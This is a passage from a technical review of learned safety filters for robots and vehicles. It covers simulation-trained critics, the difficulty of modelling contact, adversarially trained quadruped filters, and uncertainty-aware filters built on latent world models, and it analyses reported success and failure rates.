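In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) measured both safety and task completion in a simulated encounter between a car and a person crossing the road. The car does not know whether the person is a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s in one direction. It also considers nine possible destinations. The filter guards against the movements allowed by every hypothesis that remains probable enough, and it allows for the car learning more during the encounter.

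The simulated person was an adversary that had learned to cause accidents. The car with this filter stayed safe in 94.3 per cent of 1,000 trials and completed its task in 99.8 per cent. With a neural filter that guarded against every possible movement by the person, the car stayed safe in 77.7 per cent and completed its task in 37.6 per cent. Caution is expected to lower the completion rate, but the low safety rate is surprising, because a perfect worst-case filter should keep the car safe whenever it starts in the safe set. The neural approximation may have been poor, or the car may have started where no action was safe against every movement. Leaving the road also counted as unsafe, so some failures may have occurred when the car swerved off the road to avoid the person.

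The learned set failed mainly when its prediction of the person was wrong. The adversary's movements kept the car's belief close to evenly divided, which delayed the correct conclusion. In a larger test with a slightly stricter filter, the person did something outside the predicted set in 475 of 20,000 trials, and 338 of those (71 per cent) ended unsafely. When the person stayed within the predicted set, about 0.5 per cent of trials ended unsafely. Hu applied conformal prediction to the total of 438 failures and certified that the filter is safe at least 97.34 per cent of the time.

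Hu then trained a second network to recognise starting situations in which the prediction was likely to fail, so that the car would not use the filter there. The network rejected 4.67 per cent of situations, and the certified safety of the rest rose to 99.21 per cent. Of the 107 remaining failures, 101 still involved a wrong prediction. After a rejection, a more cautious filter or a human driver must take over.

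The certificate applies only to encounters with this one simulated adversary. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, but the proof does not cover them. The proof also assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which Hu acknowledges may be false when those actions strongly influence how the other person behaves.

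## Filters trained in simulation and the problem of unmodelled contact, 2020–2026

Hu trained the road-crossing car's filter in simulation, against a simulated person. Engineers also use simulation to train filters for walking robots and robot arms, partly because these filters learn from failures and thousands of falls would break a real robot. The simulator must predict what happens when a foot lands on the floor or a gripper hits a box, and this contact is one of the hardest parts of a robot's motion to simulate accurately.

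### Learning a value function from simulated failures

The reachability value function V, the smallest future margin from failure under the best control, also has a one-step form:

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)},

where h(s) is the present margin and s′ is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. Researchers train a neural network Q(s, a), called a critic, to score actions in this way. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, use a common recipe. The simulator produces many steps, each with its s, a and s′, and training moves Q(s, a) towards

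(1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

A second network learns to pick the highest-scoring action. It serves as the backup controller, taking over whenever a proposed action scores below zero.

The simulator's errors enter through the next state, s′. If simulated feet grip better than real ones, the critic scores states as safe even when recovering from them requires the extra grip. The trained filter also does not predict the next state, so online validation needs a separate model to provide a prediction to compare with the observed motion.

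The constant γ, between 0 and 1, helps training settle, but it also makes the scores overstate safety. Tabbara and colleagues use 0.9. Suppose an arm that can no longer stop in time is 12 cm from an obstacle, moves 3 cm per step and will overshoot the obstacle's surface by 3 cm. The true value is −3. Applied backwards from the collision, the formula gives −2.7 at the surface, then −2.1, −1.3, −0.3 and +0.9 at 12 cm. Even with a perfect simulator, the filter would treat an unavoidable collision five steps away as safe.

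### Why contact is hard to predict

While an arm moves through free air, a small change in its position causes only a small change in the forces on it. This stops being true at a surface. The contact force is zero until the gap closes, and then, in the simplest model, grows as

F = Kδ,

where δ is how far the arm has pressed in and K is the stiffness. On a soft surface with K = 340 N/m, a 1 mm error in the surface's position changes the force by a third of a newton. On a hard one with K = 100,000 N/m, the same error changes it by 100 N.

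Stiffness also affects the force of a collision. A part of mass m that hits a surface of stiffness K at speed v reaches a peak force of about v√(mK). A 2 kg part moving at 0.5 m/s therefore reaches 13 N on the soft surface and 224 N on the hard one. The robot's state and action just before contact are the same in both cases, so neither distance from the training data nor online validation gives any warning. On the hard surface the force peaks after about 7 ms, but the filter of Tabbara and colleagues chooses an action only every 40 ms.

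A smooth learned model adds an error of its own. Suppose a robot's sensors cannot distinguish a foot just above the floor from one carrying 100 N, and the training data contain both equally often. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts 50 N, which is wrong in both cases. Limiting the network's slope, which kept Neural Lander's force predictions stable, would increase the error here because the network would have to spread the sudden jump in force over a range of heights.

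Friction adds a second threshold. A foot holds while the sideways force stays below the load times the coefficient of friction, μ, and slides when the force exceeds that. As with tyres, gentle movements provide little information about where the threshold is.

### Quadrupeds under pulling forces and on soft ground

In an early hardware test, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) varied the rooms a robot had to navigate rather than the contact conditions. They trained the robot to navigate by camera, with a more realistic "Lab" stage between basic simulation and reality. In that stage, a learned backup controller overrode dangerous actions. They derived lower bounds of 70 to 90 per cent on performance and safety in unseen environments, then tested a quadruped in ten real indoor spaces. As with conformal prediction, the bounds hold only if new conditions resemble those used to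 compute them.

*ISAACS* (2022) introduced a way to prepare a safety controller for worse conditions by training it against an adversary. The two learn together over many simulated games, in which the adversary chooses disturbances to make the robot fail. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to quadrupeds, with an adversary that could push the robot with up to 50 N of force.

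Their filter plays one more game in the simulator before each decision. It applies the task controller's proposed action, then the safety controller takes over for up to 300 steps while the adversary attacks. The action passes only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without failing first. The check runs about 35 times a second. In simulation, a version that required only that the robot not fall during a short game had more violations than the task controller had with no filter.

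The researchers tested a Spirit 40 robot on two courses, with ten runs per controller on each. One course was flat, and they pulled the robot with a rope as it walked. The other had a 15-degree incline along one edge and two memory-foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high, which the training did not include. For comparison, they used a filter that passed an action when the critic's score exceeded a threshold they had tuned in simulation.

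| Controller | Failures under pulling | Lowest peak pull in a failed run | Failures on uneven ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 10 of 10 | 41 N | 5 of 10 |
| Critic filter | 6 of 10 | 40 N | 5 of 10 |
| Gameplay filter | 3 of 10 | 53 N | 0 of 10 |

The gameplay filter's three failures are among the clearest hardware cases in the literature. Its safety controller and adversary learned in simulation, and in all three cases the robot failed under real pulls stronger than the 50 N training maximum. The reported forces imply that nearly all ten runs exceeded this maximum, so the test does not measure the failure rate within the training range. The critic filter failed at least once at 40 N, which is within the range, so its error must have come from the simulator, the training or the threshold.

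With only ten runs, two equally good filters would show a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 failures more than a third of the time. The result on uneven ground is stronger, since a gap as large as 0 against 5 would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. It is also more surprising, because the adversary had trained with pushes, not foam. A push can probably imitate much of what happens when a foot sinks or lands early. The filter also slowed the robot, which took 41 seconds to cross the uneven ground, compared with 16 without a filter.

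In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues measured how hard a pull each controller could withstand from four directions. The adversarially trained safety controller withstood pulls of 100 to 150 N. A similar controller trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 to 57 N in three of the directions, less than the ordinary walking controller. Random training rarely produces the worst case. If a push is dangerous only when each of six properties, such as direction and timing, falls in the worst tenth of its range, one random push in a million is dangerous. But a fixed stance with no learning withstood 140 to 174 N, so a simple backup may be best where the robot can safely stand still.

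Adversarial training can leave a filter vulnerable because the adversary may not have found the worst disturbance. In simulation, the gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84 per cent of 1,000 games with random disturbances, but in only 3 per cent against a new adversary trained to defeat it. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone where failure would be catastrophic.

Later tests have been encouraging but small. *MAGICS* (2024) changed how the two sides learn, again with pushes of up to 50 N in training. A Unitree Go-2 quadruped then stayed up for 25 seconds while a person pulled it with a peak force above 120 N. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) trained a filter with forces of up to 30 N for a robot that jumps a 25 cm gap in simulation and on hardware. An earlier type of filter often got the robot across but left it vulnerable during landing, because the filter's guarantee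 ended once the robot reached the far side.

### A humanoid with simulated safety rates

Legged robots also need to avoid people and obstacles. *Agile But Safe* (2024) uses learned reachability to switch a fast legged robot to a recovery controller, and *SHIELD* (2025) applies barrier functions to learned dynamics on a humanoid. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. The filter must keep every part of the robot's body out of a region that represents a person, but the robot may fall outside that region.

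Over 4,096 simulated walks, the robot stayed out of the region 80.4 per cent of the time without a filter and 99.95 per cent with one. When it was pushed at the start, the figures were 21.5 and 85.5 per cent. A much simpler filter, which treats the robot as a point whose velocity it can set directly, reached 84.5 per cent in the push test. The one-point difference between the two filters could be due to chance.

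Zhang and colleagues ran only qualitative demonstrations on the real robot, with boxes in place of the person, so the safety rates are evidence about performance in simulation. The G1 regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. Their diagram of the "hardware control pipeline" marks some components as simulated, including the robot's dynamics and the computed lidar beams.

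The real lidar, a laser distance sensor, updates ten times a second, while the controller acts fifty times a second. The controller may therefore use obstacle positions that are 0.1 seconds old. In that time, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how such delays or sensor noise affect safety.

### An arm that learned contact from real data

Engineers can also measure the contact. Matschek, Bethge and Findeisen (2023), in *Safe Machine-Learning-supported Model Predictive Force and Motion Control in Robotics*, had a KUKA arm write on a flexible whiteboard while pressing with no more than 6 N. They modelled the force as a linear spring plus a Gaussian process fitted to 85 real measurements. The typical error was 0.41 N, against 1.06 N for the linear spring alone and 0.91 N for a nonlinear spring. The controller planned with this model and narrowed the permitted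 range from 0–6 N to 0.7–5.3 N to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

In a simulated test, a disturbance pushed the arm away from the board for one second. Without the narrower range, the controller's model predicted a force of at least 0.1 N, but the simulated force fell below zero, meaning the pen had lost contact. With the narrower range, the pen stayed on the board.

In this simulation, a larger Gaussian process represented the real board. A real board cannot pull on a pen, so the true force would have stopped at zero. The simulated force instead passed smoothly through zero and became negative, and the controller's proof also assumes a smooth force. The test therefore covers the approach to losing contact but not the pen's return to the board, when an impact could occur.

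On the real arm, the controller with the linear spring model became unstable, and the one with the nonlinear spring model exceeded the force limit. The learned model performed best, but its force error was only about 14 per cent smaller than the nonlinear spring model's, compared with 67.5 per cent smaller in simulation. The real arm's own motion also differed from the model. Matschek and colleagues left changing surroundings to later work. As with the slippery road, switching to a stiffer board would not raise the learned model's uncertainty estimate.

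### Arms left out of training

Tabbara and colleagues tested entirely in simulation whether one filter could protect several kinds of robot. They used five two-armed robots, five tasks and an obstacle that the task planner had no information about. They trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter, robot included in training | Filter, robot left out |
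| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

On average, the filter lost about 40 per cent of its benefit on a robot left out of training. Nearly all of the loss came from the Aloha and the Piper, and on the Piper the filter did more harm than good. Two robots had slightly fewer collisions when left out. Each figure in that column comes from a single trained filter, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also matter. The filter intervened on 9.2 per cent of steps on unfamiliar robots and 13.2 per cent on familiar ones. The critic may overestimate the safety of unfamiliar arms, though the paper does not test that explanation.

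The shift explains only part of the failure rate, because the filter still allowed collisions in two runs out of five on robots it had trained with. In runs with a collision, the average contact force was about 280 N both with and without the filter. The average across all runs fell from 180 to 114 N because fewer runs had collisions, and runs without one count as zero. The filter's margin measures distance to the obstacle, so nothing in its training rewarded a softer impact.

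### Corrections that move the task controller off its data

A filter can also cause a distribution shift for the controller it protects. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues studied this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) with diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of actions. No filter pushes the robot arm aside during the demonstrations, so the policy never learns what to do after such a push.

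In the hardware test, a Franka arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. The test compared three setups, with 30 runs each. Without a filter, the arm finished the task in 77 per cent of runs but broke the safety rule in all of them. With a control barrier function that steered it away from the person, it finished in 43 per cent. With a filter that only slowed or stopped the arm along its planned path, it finished in 80 per cent and never broke the rule.

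Plots of the arm's motion support the proposed explanation. The barrier function often pushed the gripper outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy struggled to recover, whereas braking kept the gripper inside that region. Römer and colleagues had also left velocity out of the policy's inputs, so slowing or stopping the arm did not make those inputs unfamiliar. In simulation the gap was even larger, with average success of 4 per cent for the barrier function and 69 per cent for braking. But success with the braking filter was only 41 per cent when it handled the policy's actions one at a time, so displacing the gripper is not the only way a filter can disrupt a policy.

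The hardware comparison between the two filters measured completed tasks and time, so it does not show that a displaced policy causes more accidents. Braking also has limits, since an arm that stops in front of a stationary box will wait there indefinitely, and a robot that stops mid-stride may fall.

Another remedy is to train the task controller with the filter already in place. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the average task score from 9.0 to 19.2 and the safety rate from 98.4 to 100 per cent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports a similar benefit in simulated games. Policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and performance fell.

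The filter also needs training data from its own interventions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the backup controller's runs from the training data, safety in their simplest simulation fell from 100 to 84 per cent on average, with large differences between training runs. The critic was probably trained on too little data from the states that the backup controller visits.

### Choosing a defence against contact errors

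Random and adversarial training both require engineers to choose a range of disturbances in advance. Adversarial training searches that range more thoroughly and performed better in the hardware pull tests, but a wider range can make the robot more cautious everywhere. Fitting a model to real contact removes some of the guesswork, but is most useful for repeated work on a known surface, because someone must first collect the data by touching that surface safely.

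A filter can limit impact energy without a model of the contact. Römer and colleagues use such limits for tasks in which the robot arm is meant to touch a person, following the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. If a collision is possible, the filter keeps the arm's kinetic energy, ½mv², below a threshold based on injury research. The table converts their thresholds to speeds for an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg.

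| Possible contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand that can move away | 0.265 J | 0.51 m/s |
| Hand that the arm could trap | 0.014 J | 0.12 m/s |
| Eye | 0.001 J | 0.03 m/s |

The filter still needs the arm's mass and speed, and limits on how fast the person can move. It does not have to predict stiffness or friction at the point of contact, the quantities a simulator is most likely to get wrong. The drawback is that the arm has to move slowly near people.

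This defence suits a mounted arm, which can lose its energy by braking, but a falling robot gains energy from gravity. A 30 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops half a metre gains about 150 J, more than 500 times the limit for a free hand, so its filter has to control where it falls.

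## Filters built on learned world models of camera images, 2022–2026

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag or a tower of blocks falling, are easy to recognise in a camera image but hard to describe with equations. The motion of a soft bag in a gripper, for example, is difficult to simulate. Researchers have therefore built safety filters on latent world models, which predict how a compressed version of the camera images, called a latent, changes with the robot's actions. These filters learn almost everything from recordings, so they are less reliable in situations the recordings leave out.

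### Keeping the robot close to its data

Two earlier methods are designed to keep the robot within its training data, whether or not the unfamiliar states are dangerous. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) use state measurements rather than images and train a network to estimate P(s, a), the density of the training data at state s and action a. The simplest rule, permitting any action with P(s, a) above a threshold c, can fail because a common action can lead to a state in which every available action is rare. The robot then cannot avoid leaving the data.

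Their model instead scores an action by the rarest situation the robot will have to pass through afterwards:

G(s₀, a₀) = the minimum, over all later actions, of the maximum of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) over all times t.

The robot may take the action if G is at most −log c. G is the reachability value function with data density in place of the distance to an obstacle. Suppose c is 0.1. One action has a density of 0.3 but leads to states where no action exceeds 0.01, while another has a density of 0.2 and leads to states where the robot can stay at 0.2. The simple rule permits both actions, but the Lyapunov density model permits only the second. Kang and colleagues show that planning further ahead does not fix the simple rule, because for any planning horizon there is a dataset on which it fails, even when the planner knows the dynamics perfectly.

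The method can keep a robot from doing its task if the threshold is too strict. In tests with a simulated one-legged hopper, the hopper fell over with a loose threshold and hopped to its target with a moderate one. With a strict threshold, it stayed close to the data by standing still. The size of the permitted region also depends on how people collected the data. In a simple unstable system, data from random actions let the system stay only within a small region, while data from a stabilising controller left most of the region with dense data usable.

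*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to camera images. The training data contain only safe demonstrations, but a barrier function needs examples of both safe and unsafe states, so the method generates the unsafe ones. One network learns which actions the demonstrators tend to take. The method then picks random actions that this network rates as unlikely, predicts one step ahead in the latent space, and labels the resulting states unsafe. The barrier function is trained to be positive on recorded states and negative on generated ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition for the recorded actions.

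They tested it in two simulations, one of a robot crossing a room with an obstacle and one of a car in a corridor. The task controllers did not account for the obstacle or the corridor's bends. In the table, "intervention" is the sum of squared changes to the commands.

| Filter | Room: time in violation | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
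| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Strictest limit on unlikely actions | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Best limit on disagreement among models | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The last two filters each tried 200 random actions and let the original command through if none passed, which may explain part of their poor results. The barrier function's success also depends on careful demonstrators, who must avoid every state from which a crash is inevitable. The method treats an unusual action as unsafe even if the demonstrators left it out only because they didn't need it. Castañeda and colleagues give no guarantee, because training enforces the barrier condition only at the recorded points.

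### Learning what failure looks like

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) also uses recordings of failures, so that the filter can learn which outcomes are bad. An encoder turns the latest images into a latent z, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent, z′, from z and an action a. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is positive for safe scenes and negative for failures. The value function V(z) is learned with the one-step formula used for filters trained in simulation, but the classifier replaces the measured margin and the world model replaces the simulator. Training starts from the latent of a recorded image and continues through a short sequence of predicted latents, called imagination. In operation, the filter predicts the latent one step after the proposed action, and the backup controller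 takes over if V is too low there.

In a simulated driving test, the backup controller avoided an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions where escape was possible. A filter with access to the car's true position avoided it from 246. In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 per cent and left no task unfinished.

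The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of sweets. The 1,300 recordings included 150 pick-ups with spills and 150 without. Nakamura and colleagues made the task controller unsafe by training it on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter cut the number of runs with spills by 63.6 per cent, which is consistent with a fall from 11 of 15 runs to 4. In all but one of the remaining failures, less than 5 per cent of the contents fell out.

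Nakamura and colleagues also trained a driving filter on recordings without any right turns. It classified a position as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The filter was too cautious because its training data lacked a way of escaping, whereas a lack of dangerous examples can make a filter not cautious enough.

### An imagined escape

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that must avoid a rectangular area. The training recordings never showed the car inside the area. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter based on these predictions scores the action as safe and allows it. Training can make the problem worse because the value function takes the maximum over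 actions, which favours any action wrongly predicted to lead to safety.

The world model has learned to produce latents like those in its training data, and may do so even when given an action unlike any in that data. Checking only the predicted latent can therefore miss the unfamiliar action. To address this, Seo and colleagues score the transition, meaning the current latent together with the action.

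They compared several scores using 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden region. A filter that measured the density of latents alone classified 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe. Measuring the density of latents and actions together reduced this to 12 per cent, and the disagreement score they chose reduced it to 5 per cent. The car stayed safe in 64 per cent of runs when the first filter's backup controller drove it, 77 per cent with the second's and 97 per cent with the third's.

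### Measuring disagreement

The disagreement comes from an ensemble of five or ten small networks, separate from the world model. Each starts with different random weights and learns to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. Their predictions usually agree where training data is plentiful and differ more elsewhere.

Some outcomes are also random, and more data would not make them predictable. Each network therefore predicts a bell curve rather than a single value, and the score is

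u = H(average of the networks' bell curves) − average of H(each bell curve),

where H is the entropy, a measure of spread. If every network predicts the same bell curve, u is zero however wide the curve is. For two networks in one dimension, with equal standard deviations σ and means a distance d apart, the entropy that Seo and colleagues use gives

u = −ln[(1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)) / 2].

This is 0.12 when the means are one standard deviation apart and 0.67 when they are four apart, close to the maximum of 0.69.

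The filter treats a transition as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε, which conformal prediction sets from held-out recordings. The margin in the value function becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. As with the Lyapunov density model, the filter looks ahead and avoids states from which every way out is unfamiliar. But it also knows about recorded failures, so it does not have to treat familiar situations as safe.

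The ensemble matters most when data are scarce. In another driving test, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert drives around an obstacle with different numbers of random drives. With 100 random drives, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 0.75 for the plain latent filter and 0.92 for the one with the ensemble. With 500, both reached 0.97.

### Block plucking and Jenga

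In the larger simulation, a Franka arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts. Each filter then supervised the same task controller from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Failed | Left unfinished | Succeeded safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
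| Plain latent filter | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Variant that does not separate randomness from lack of data | 18% | 28% | 54% |

The uncertainty-aware filter gave the best balance, though the variant in the last row had slightly fewer failures. It improved on the plain filter by intervening much more often, overriding the controller 38 per cent of the time compared with 7 per cent.

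With a different task controller that imitated human-style demonstrations, failures rose from 44 per cent without a filter to 51 per cent with the plain filter. The uncertainty-aware filter reduced them to 15 per cent but left 28 per cent of tasks unfinished. A plausible reason for the increase is that the plain filter's backup controller chooses actions with the same value function, so it may pick an unfamiliar action whose safety that function overestimates.

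Seo and colleagues also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. With the original task controller, the plain filter lost nearly all its benefit under these changes. The failure rate was 52 per cent without a filter, 49 per cent with the plain filter and 22 per cent with the uncertainty-aware one.

In the hardware test, the arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The 720 training recordings consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. A person first controlled the arm by hand while the filter corrected dangerous movements. The researchers then replayed the commands from 50 attempts in which the tower had fallen. About 41 runs (82 per cent) failed with the plain filter and about 4 (8 per cent) with the uncertainty-aware one. The plain filter failed this often even though the researchers had raised its intervention threshold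 to give it a better chance.

This is strong evidence that the plain filter was unreliable near a collapse, but weaker evidence about distribution shift. Most ways for the tower to fall were absent from the training data, but the average model error was only about 17 per cent higher with the plain filter, and Seo and colleagues do not show which collapses began with an unfamiliar transition. The replay also included only failures, so it does not measure how often the better filter would have spoiled a successful attempt. Replayed commands also do not change after the filter moves the arm, whereas a person or an ordinary controller would respond.

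Seo and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the rate at which the detector wrongly flags familiar transitions, but not the safety of the whole robot. They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. They suggest halting the robot and calling a person if even the backup action produces high disagreement.

### Filters that loosen as data arrive

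If a filter restricts the robot to familiar transitions, the robot may never collect the data it needs to do more. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Dyna-SAuR, whose filter also avoids both failures and transitions on which an ensemble disagrees, though it works on state measurements rather than camera images.

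Dyna-SAuR first trains an ensemble on recorded data, then trains the filter entirely inside this learned model. A task controller then trains in the real environment (a simulator in the paper's tests) with the filter active. The new data lower the ensemble's uncertainty about more transitions, so the next filter can permit more actions.

The filter divides the possible actions with a straight cut and permits only those on one side. For a machine with a single command between −1 and 1, the filter outputs one number, u. The sign of u determines which side is permitted, and its size determines how strict the filter is. When u is 0.75, the filter allows only commands of at least 0.5, and when u is 0.1, it allows any command above −0.8. Training rewards the filter for keeping the machine in safe, well-understood states and penalises large values of u, so the filter learns not to restrict the controller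 more than necessary.

On a task in which a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. It had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods on both this task and a simulated two-legged walker. But on the walker, its performance stopped improving, and a method without any safety mechanism performed better. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the region of certainty is hard to expand efficiently when the state has many variables. The walker's state has 17 variables, while a camera image has thousands.

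Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a similar certainty limit into a predictive filter. For each step of the backup plan, the filter computes a region that should contain every possible outcome. The whole region must satisfy the safety constraints and lie where the ensemble is certain. The certainty score, for each state variable, is

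variance from randomness / (variance from randomness + variance from disagreement).

With a random variance of 1, the score is 0.8 when the disagreement variance is 0.25 and 0.2 when it is 4. The filter requires the average score to stay above a chosen minimum. Earlier predictive filters with neural ensembles had no such minimum, so their plans could pass through regions where the model's errors happened to favor the plan. In simulated benchmarks, a simplified version of the new filter made exploration substantially safer than the earlier filters did, and the task controller performed about as well as with standard training.

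The proof assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is correct wherever its certainty is high, and that the region of certainty only grows as data arrive. Both assumptions are reasonable for a machine that stays the same, but a worn motor or a slippery floor could break them without making the networks disagree.

### When every network makes the same mistake

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested Seo and colleagues' filter on a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. Inside the zone, the filter's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had been trained on many similar images and actions, so their predictions still agreed with one another after the change in speed made them wrong.

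Another filter in the comparison adjusted its caution by checking the value function against its training target. This check also failed, showing no error for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value function and its target came from the same wrong world model.

This is one of the cases that most clearly meet the criteria in the first section. The filter relied on learned dynamics and a learned value function, and a known change after training led to a crash. The crash happened only in simulation, but the mechanism is the same as on the slippery road.

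Cao and Bansal's repair compares the latent that the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the next image. The distance between them is the observed error. From recent errors, an adaptive form of conformal prediction sets a radius q, and the filter replaces the value at the predicted latent z′ with

the minimum of V(z) over all latents z within a distance q of z′.

When predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter behaves almost as before. When they are poor, the filter searches for the worst plausible outcome nearby and intervenes sooner. In the driving example, the prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the fast zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

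In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed attempts under each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter and the self-checking one mostly failed. Seo and colleagues' filter did well because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten frames old, a delay of two thirds of a second. Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many attempts, twice as many as the best alternative.

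In a simulated task with a fragile vase, Seo and colleagues' filter had the lowest failure rate, ahead of Cao and Bansal's new method, after the researchers disturbed the world model's timing, but often stalled and left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius using errors from ordinary recordings, so an error far beyond that range does not make their filter any more cautious. Like the Berkeley drone's validation, their method reacts only after a wrong prediction, and it has no formal safety guarantee.

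Another option is to prepare the filter for wrong predictions during training. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds disturbances to the predicted latents while the filter learns, much as the gameplay filter's adversary pushed a simulated quadruped. It tests the approach on simulated manipulation.

### What the camera and the encoder leave out

All these checks work on the latent, so they depend on what information the encoder keeps. A hot pan and a cold pan may produce identical images, in which case the encoder gives them the same latent and any filter that uses only the latent must treat them alike. Touching the hot pan is dangerous even if the prediction error is zero and the networks' predictions match perfectly.

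*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) separates two causes of this problem. In the first, the image contains the relevant detail but the encoder discards it, for instance because it hardly helps to predict the next latent. A better encoder can recover such detail. In the second, as with the pan, the information never reached the camera, so no encoder can recover it and the robot would need another sensor, such as a thermometer.

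They also measure how often safe and dangerous situations are mixed together. They group recorded transitions with similar latents and actions, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions that are in a group with at least one dangerous one. If 150 of 1,000 safe transitions are in mixed groups, the overlap is 15 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 150 to catch every recorded danger. A finer filter can separate some transitions within a group, but not two with identical latents and actions.

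Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use safety labels in a simulated navigation task: training a classifier on the latents of an existing world model, including the labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder only for safety. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. When all the filters were calibrated to the same limit on missed dangers, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the agent reach the most goals. That calibration can still fail under distribution shift, even with a better encoder.

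Pre-trained vision networks are another way to keep useful detail. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, as the encoder and trained their world model to predict how its output would change. They report that the filter also worked with bag colours and backgrounds absent from the robot's recordings. They did not test the same filter with an encoder trained from scratch, so the result does not show how much the pre-training contributed. Seo and colleagues' Jenga filter, which had no pre-trained encoder, also tolerated some changes of block colour, and halted when the scene looked very different.

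A general vision network may recognise a bag in any colour, but the world model has to learn how the bag moves from the robot's own recordings. A heavier filling or a more slippery lining could change that motion without changing how the bag looks. The sweets inside the bag were also hidden from the cameras, so the filter had to infer the risk of a spill from the bag's shape and movement. This was often enough, because the robot handled the same kind of bag for most of its training.

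## How filters are stress-tested and how failures get reported

Much of what we know about failures of learned filters comes from papers that introduce a better filter. For example, Seo and colleagues documented the plain latent filter, which let most of the Jenga towers fall, because they had built a replacement for it. Researchers who find a failure they cannot repair have less reason to write about it, and a company that abandons a robot project may publish nothing.

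### How selection distorts the numbers

Researchers who want to show an improvement choose conditions in which the older method does badly, and they usually build their own version of it. The failure rate they report for the older method is therefore good evidence that a failure can happen, but weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

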